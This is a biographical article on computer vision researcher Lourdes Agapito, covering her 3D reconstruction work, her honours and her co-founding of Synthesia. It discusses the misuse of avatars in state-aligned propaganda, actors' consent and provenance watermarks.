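| Method | Average depth error (%) | Depths within 3% of the true value (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COLMAP | 9.3 | 67.8 |
| Spann3R | 5.0 | 57.1 |
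| DUSt3R | 3.7 | 68.2 |
| Pow3R, without extra information | 3.6 | 68.0 |
| VGGT | 2.4 | 81.3 |
| π³ | 1.8 | 85.6 |
| AMB3R | 1.7 | 87.3 |

AMB3R has the best averages, though its lead over π³ is small and its training data included one of the five collections. Spann3R can take in a stream of images but is less accurate than DUSt3R. COLMAP does badly on average but has the lowest error of all, 0.7%, on a collection of small objects photographed in a laboratory.

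Wang and Agapito tested how much of the improvement over VGGT comes from storing the scene in 3D by replacing the 3D stage with an extra network that works on the images. The average depth error was 2.3% with no extra stage, 1.8% with the 2D one and 1.7% with the 3D one, so most of the gain came from adding a stage of either kind. The 3D design made more difference when they measured complete reconstructions of the scenes in one collection, where the errors were 6.0%, 5.3% and 4.6%, in the same order.

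The estimates of real size had average errors of 6% to 10% on four of the collections and 241% on the laboratory objects. Some of those objects are toy buildings on a plain white table, and the learned prior led the network to treat them as real buildings.

AMB3R can also track a moving camera. It processes the video eight frames at a time, comparing them with up to ten earlier frames it has kept. On a standard set of indoor videos, its average error in the camera's position was 3.2 cm, compared with 7.1 cm for the best earlier method of the same kind and 47.9 cm for Spann3R. On another set, AMB3R's camera positions differed from a careful COLMAP reconstruction by an average of 2.1 cm, while the positions that earlier researchers had treated as true in their tests differed from it by 5.7 cm.

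Wang and Agapito handled unordered photographs by dividing the collection into small groups and joining them step by step. Their method estimated the relative rotation of two cameras to within 5 degrees in 98% of cases, compared with 81% for the best earlier method. Accuracy in estimating the direction from one camera to the other improved much less, from 80% to 82%.

AMB3R can wrongly connect similar-looking photographs of different places. It can also fail when moving objects fill most of the view, because it was trained on static scenes. Its camera positions do not satisfy geometric constraints as strictly as COLMAP's, so Wang and Agapito suggest refining them with bundle adjustment, the joint refinement that Agapito used at Oxford. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which presents a successor to VGGT, also recommends using a network's prediction as the starting point for such a refinement, and reports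 good results on moving scenes.

*Unravel* points out that pointmap methods recover only what the camera sees and do not divide the scene into objects. FroDO, by contrast, reconstructed individual objects. A robot could use a pointmap to avoid a chair, but a designer could not select the chair and rotate it.

Agapito's group has also continued to work on changing shapes. MorpheuS (2024) reconstructs a moving object from all sides using one camera that also records depth. It relies on a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, for the sides out of view. ML Anthology's *Agapito, Lourdes* lists two more papers from 2025, one on producing new views of a scene and one on using AI models to judge computer-generated 3D objects. Alessio Del Bue, a co-author of the first, had been publishing with her on deforming shapes since 2004.

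### Standing in the field and honours

Agapito was a programme chair of two of the three leading computer vision conferences, CVPR in 2016 and ICCV in 2023. The field publishes much of its best work at conferences, and programme chairs run the process that decides which papers to accept. She was also general chair of 3DV, a smaller conference on 3D vision, in 2021. The Prairie Institute lists keynote talks by her at the robotics conference ICRA in 2017 and at 3DV in 2022. The British Machine Vision Association, the field's UK society, elected her to its executive committee, where she was serving in 2020 and 2021.

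In 2021 Agapito gave a talk, *Perceiving the 3D World from Images and Video*, at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. She had told LDV Capital the year before why the subject matters. Many tasks need only 2D information, she said, but a robot that empties a dishwasher has to recognise each object, estimate its shape and work out how to grasp it. She said AI was good at "very specific problems that have an input and an output", and she expected 3D perception to be crucial for AI to generalise further.

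In February 2023 the technology news site Sifted named her one of Europe's 20 "generative AI power players" for her part in Synthesia, as UCLB's *UCL Professor Lourdes Agapito, Co-Founder of Synthesia* (2023) reported.

In 2026 she became a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering (FREng). The Fellowship has more than 1,700 members, who nominate and elect new Fellows. The Academy chose 75 people at its annual general meeting on 23 September and was due to admit them at a ceremony in London on 19 October (UKERC, 2026).

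Heriot-Watt University's *Two Heriot-Watt academics elected Fellows of the Royal Academy of Engineering* (2026) says the award recognises exceptional contributions to engineering and technology, and includes artificial intelligence among the new Fellows' fields. This is the general standard for election, and does not show the relative weight the Academy gave to Agapito's research and to Synthesia.

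## Co-founding Synthesia and her statements on consent and provenance

Agapito founded Synthesia in 2017 with Matthias Niessner, Victor Riparbelli and Steffen Tjerrild. Synthesia lists the same four founders in *Victor Riparbelli*, a profile of its chief executive. Accounts differ on how they came to start the company.

### Three accounts of the origin

Agapito told LDV Capital in August 2020 that Synthesia's founders met through Digital Catapult, which she described as a government organisation that wanted to build a "4D capture studio" in London. Such a studio surrounds a performer with cameras and records their 3D shape as it changes over time, the fourth dimension. She said that during this project the founders began to discuss how to help people who make video to synthesise it.

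UCLB, UCL's commercialisation company, wrote in 2023 that Synthesia "emerged from research at UCL Computer Science", without naming a paper or patent. Riparbelli credited Niessner, a professor at the Technical University of Munich. In *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me* (2024), an *MIT Technology Review* article reprinted by ISPR, he recalled coming across Niessner's research on transferring expressions from one person's face to another's. In his view, no earlier deep-learning system had generated realistic video.

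All three accounts can be true, since one is about how the founders met and the other two are about the technology. Riparbelli's account fits the first products best, because they relied on expression transfer. Agapito's research on single-camera video of deforming faces is closely related, but UCLB did not say which UCL research it meant, and she did not tell LDV Capital that the company came out of her laboratory.

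Agapito said what each founder contributed. Riparbelli and Tjerrild, who became chief operating and financial officer, saw how to turn the technology into a business and knew how to approach investors. They had previously worked together on a cryptocurrency project. Agapito and Niessner came from the scientific side. Jon Starck, the first chief technology officer, also joined at the beginning, after many years in visual effects.

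Her own duties are less clear. In 2020 she spoke of combining her professorship with "entrepreneurship with Synthesia", but did not describe her tasks. In 2024 she and Vittorio Ferrari, the company's Director of Science, gave a keynote, *Synthesia* (Agapito and Ferrari, 2024), at the European Conference on Computer Vision on how the technology had developed from research papers into a product. The speakers' biographies list Ferrari as leading research groups at the company and Agapito only as its co-founder. She was still representing Synthesia's science seven years after its founding, but there is no public evidence that she has held an operating post or helped decide what customers may make.

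### From dubbing to typed scripts

Synthesia began with dubbing. One early project was an appeal against malaria by the footballer David Beckham. According to Feed Magazine, Beckham read from a teleprompter in essentially a single shot. Native speakers affected by malaria supplied the voices in other languages, and Synthesia's software changed Beckham's mouth movements to match theirs.

Expression transfer can use the same kind of mixture formula as Agapito's research, with two sets of basic shapes:

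X = μ + a₁A₁ + … + aₘAₘ + e₁E₁ + … + eₙEₙ

The A shapes describe how one person's face differs from the average, μ, and the E shapes describe how a face moves. A program fits this model to footage of Beckham and of the other speaker. It keeps Beckham's a weights and head position, but replaces his e weights with the speaker's, frame by frame. If the speaker's weight for an open jaw rises from 0.2 to 0.8 on a vowel, so does Beckham's, but his jaw keeps its own shape. A neural network then turns the new face shape into a realistic picture, including the teeth and the lighting. Synthesia's software may have differed in its details from this general method.

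By the time of the 2020 interview, the company was launching a product that needed no second performer. Agapito explained that Synthesia recorded real people, captured 3D models of them, and could then synthesise new videos of them saying whatever the customer typed. She did not describe how the text became video, but systems of this kind usually turn the text into speech, predict the mouth shape for each moment of sound, and then generate the frames. At 25 frames per second, a one-minute message needs 1,500 mouth shapes, all in time with the voice.

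The result is an avatar, a digital likeness of a person that can speak a chosen script. Synthesia had a limited number of them in 2020, and Agapito said it could also build custom ones as a premium service. It was still working on body language. She said the pandemic had brought in customers because companies that could not film wanted to make something new out of old footage.

In February 2020, Synthesia and the news agency Reuters presented a prototype that turned data from sports matches into news reports with a presenter on screen. LDV Capital called these the world's first automated, presenter-led video reports.

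Making an avatar has since become much easier. By the time of TED's podcast interview with Riparbelli, *How AI digital doppelgängers could change the way we communicate*, a five-minute video of the person was enough. In September 2026 a TechCrunch journalist needed only some photographs and about two minutes of recorded speech, according to InternetUA's *У Нью-Йорку створили інтерактивний аватар журналіста* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the journalist's article. One version of this avatar could hold a conversation. Software turned each question into text, a language model wrote an answer, a synthetic voice spoke it, and a video model animated the picture. Synthesia limited the avatar to the contents of one article, and the avatar steered back to that subject when the journalist asked about other things.

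Capturing a detailed 3D model of someone in a studio requires their cooperation. But photographs and two minutes of speech are available online for many people, so their protection from being modelled without consent now depends on the company's checks.

### The company in 2026

In January 2026 Synthesia raised $200 million at a $4 billion valuation in a round led by Google Ventures. Alexandru Voica (2026), Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, announced the funding in *Synthesia raises $200 million Series E at $4 billion valuation* and wrote that more than 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used the product. The company offered over 240 avatars and 160 languages, mainly for training and internal communication.

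Synthesia's revenue rose 94% to $113.2 million in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*, which draws on the company's filed accounts. Its loss before tax also grew, from $59.2 million to $69.9 million. The valuation was therefore about 35 times the previous year's revenue.

Synthesia planned to spend the money on "agents", avatars that answer employees' questions and rehearse situations with them. Its newer products include a tool that makes videos from a chat prompt (Synthesia, *Introducing Syren*) and a service that lets developers put live avatars on their own websites (Synthesia, *Interactive Avatar API*). Synthesia has also announced that customers can make videos from within Anthropic's Claude.

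### Her position in 2020

A deepfake is synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not, though many people reserve the word for uses without consent. Abigail Hunter-Syed of LDV Capital, an investor in Synthesia, asked Agapito how she responded to fears of misuse. The question was friendly and gave her a chance to show that the technology had good uses.

Agapito replied that Synthesia had "a very strong ethics code". She said one of the founders' first decisions was that they would "always need consent from everyone" involved. This included the people the company filmed for translations, who lend their voices and movements to someone else's face. She also said the company was trying to make the public more aware of the technology.

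Her third point was about provenance, a record of where a video came from and how it was made or altered. She wanted each video to have "a unique kind of code" that would provide this record. She said that something similar had already happened for images, so the industry knew a good deal about how to do it. She did not say how the code would work or who would be able to read it.

Hunter-Syed did not ask whether an actor's consent should extend to the words the avatar speaks. Agapito said "we" throughout, so her answers describe a policy she supported as a co-founder in 2020. They do not show what she thought of rules the company made later.

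She appears to have said very little publicly about consent or provenance since then. The abstract of her 2024 keynote covers the technology and the research behind it. When Synthesia's avatars appeared in propaganda, Riparbelli and Voica spoke for the company.

### Avatars in propaganda

In late 2022, analysts at Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found two videos from an outlet called Wolf News. A pro-Chinese network known as Spamouflage was promoting them on social media. One attacked the US government's record on gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-China cooperation.

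According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, the analysts at first took the two presenters for paid actors. A reverse image search found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including an advertisement for freight services in which the man introduces himself as an avatar. The analysts then found the pair in Synthesia's catalogue, under the names Anna and Jason. It was the first time Graphika had seen a state-aligned campaign use video of AI-generated fictitious people. The campaign had little success, as none of the videos the analysts identified had more than 300 views.

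In January 2023, videos spread on WhatsApp supporting the military government of Burkina Faso, where Ibrahim Traoré had taken power in a coup the previous September. Several avatars read the same script, which asked people to support "the authorities of the transition". Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of ‘Americans’ Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that the videos were made with Synthesia, but could not identify who made them.

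A month later, avatars with American accents presented good news about Venezuela on a YouTube channel called House of News Español. One video, which questioned whether the country's economy was really in ruins, had 270,000 views. Minor pro-government figures shared the videos on Twitter and TikTok as if they were foreign press coverage, and state television presenters then showed them directly from tweets. Adrián González, whose organisation Cazadores de Fake News had drawn attention to the videos, told Vice that showing them this way let the presenters avoid responsibility for the content. He suspected an organised strategy but could not attribute the videos to the government. YouTube later suspended five accounts, including House of News, according to The Irish Times' *Deep fake news videos ramp up misinformation in Venezuela* (2023).

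Synthesia already had rules against such videos. Its website said it did not tolerate political content and screened everything before release. In a promotional video, one of the avatars later used in the Burkina Faso campaign said it was "impossible" to spread misinformation with the product, because moderators made sure nobody broke the rules.

The company banned the users behind the Burkina Faso and Venezuela videos but did not identify them publicly. Riparbelli condemned the misuse and told Vice that the Burkina Faso scripts were hard to catch because they contained no explicit language and "require deep contextual understanding". His explanation is fair, since a call to support the authorities contains no forbidden words, and a moderator has to know who the authorities are and how they came to power. But it also means the company had promised more than its moderation could do.

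After the Venezuela case, Synthesia promised an urgent review of its moderation. Voica told GZERO Media (2024) that by July 2024 the company allowed news content only from news organisations with enterprise accounts, and checked people's identity before making avatars of them. Synthesia described its general approach in a case study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation*. It moderates at the point of creation, so it can reject a script before a video is made, whereas a social network can only act on a video that already exists.

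The news rule makes the moderators' job easier, because they can tell that a script imitates a news bulletin without knowing whether the script is true. Applied properly, the rule would have stopped Wolf News and House of News. It would not have covered the Burkina Faso videos, which were personal appeals, so the company still has to recognise political content in videos like those.

### What the actors had agreed to

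Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600. He later learned that videos promoting Traoré had used his image. "I don't have rich parents and needed the money," he told the *Guardian*, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025).

Dan Dewhirst, another British actor, took his concerns about the scope of his 2021 contract to his agent, his union and lawyers, and Synthesia gave him assurances about his avatar, according to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face*. His face then appeared in the Venezuelan propaganda.

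PetaPixel's *Actors are Regretting Licensing Their Likeness to AI Companies* (2025) reported that Voica acknowledged in 2025 that "a few videos slipped our content moderation" three years earlier. The article also describes a case outside Synthesia, in which the South Korean actor Simon Lee licensed his image to an AI marketing company and later saw it in misleading videos.

Yeates and Dewhirst had both agreed to the use of their likenesses, so the company had technically followed the rule Agapito described. That rule prevents the most obvious abuse, making an avatar of someone without their consent. It works well for people who make avatars of themselves and write their own scripts, but an actor who becomes a stock avatar agrees only once, and thousands of strangers then write the scripts.

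Asking the actor to approve each script would solve this, but it would remove much of the product's appeal, which is that a customer can turn text into a video within minutes. A contract can instead exclude whole subjects, such as politics. The actor then has to rely on the company to enforce the exclusion, and enforcement failed in 2022 and 2023. Models in stock photographs also have little control over where their pictures appear, but a synthetic video can show the actor speaking in favour of a military government.

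In March 2025 Synthesia set aside $1 million in shares for actors who help create its avatars. The shares give them a stake in the company's success but no control over the scripts.

### What a provenance mark can show

One form of provenance code is a signed record attached to the file. The maker's software calculates a digital fingerprint, a short number that depends on every part of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. If someone films the screen or removes the record, the copy has no valid signature. Compressing the video again also changes the fingerprint, so the check fails even though the video looks the same.

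A watermark, by contrast, is part of the picture. In a simple version, the maker adds a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, to the brightness values. On a scale from 0 to 255, the change is invisible. To find the mark, a program subtracts the image's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products. In an unmarked image, the products almost cancel out. With a million pixels and a standard deviation in brightness of 50, their average is typically about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05. In a marked image it is about 1, or 20 times as large.

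This mark can survive some compression, but cropping or resizing the picture moves the pixels out of line with the pattern, and the average falls back towards zero. More advanced watermarks allow for such changes. A stronger pattern is harder to remove but easier to see. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote in *Synthetic media and its identification and detection* that current watermarking tools are reportedly vulnerable to tampering and may reduce the quality of the video.

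The Venezuelan videos would have been a hard test of provenance methods. They went from YouTube to Twitter and then to television, and a signed record would probably have been lost on the way. A good watermark might have lasted, but people watching television cannot check for one. Only a visible label would have reached them, and an editor could have cropped or covered it.

An intact code could have shown that the video came from Synthesia and when. It could have identified the customer only if the company had chosen to include that information, and in these cases the company kept its customers' names private. The code could not have shown whether the claims about Venezuela's economy were true or whether the actor would have agreed to make them. A missing code also does not prove that a video is real, since many other programs generate video without adding one.

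On its website, Synthesia now displays the name of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes provenance records, and labels AI-generated content under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. This is close to what Agapito hoped for in 2020, though displaying the name does not prove that every customer's video carries a record.

Graphika identified the Wolf News presenters without any such code, because their faces appeared in a public catalogue and in other customers' advertisements. That method would not work for a custom avatar used in only one campaign, so investigators would need a provenance mark much more in that case.
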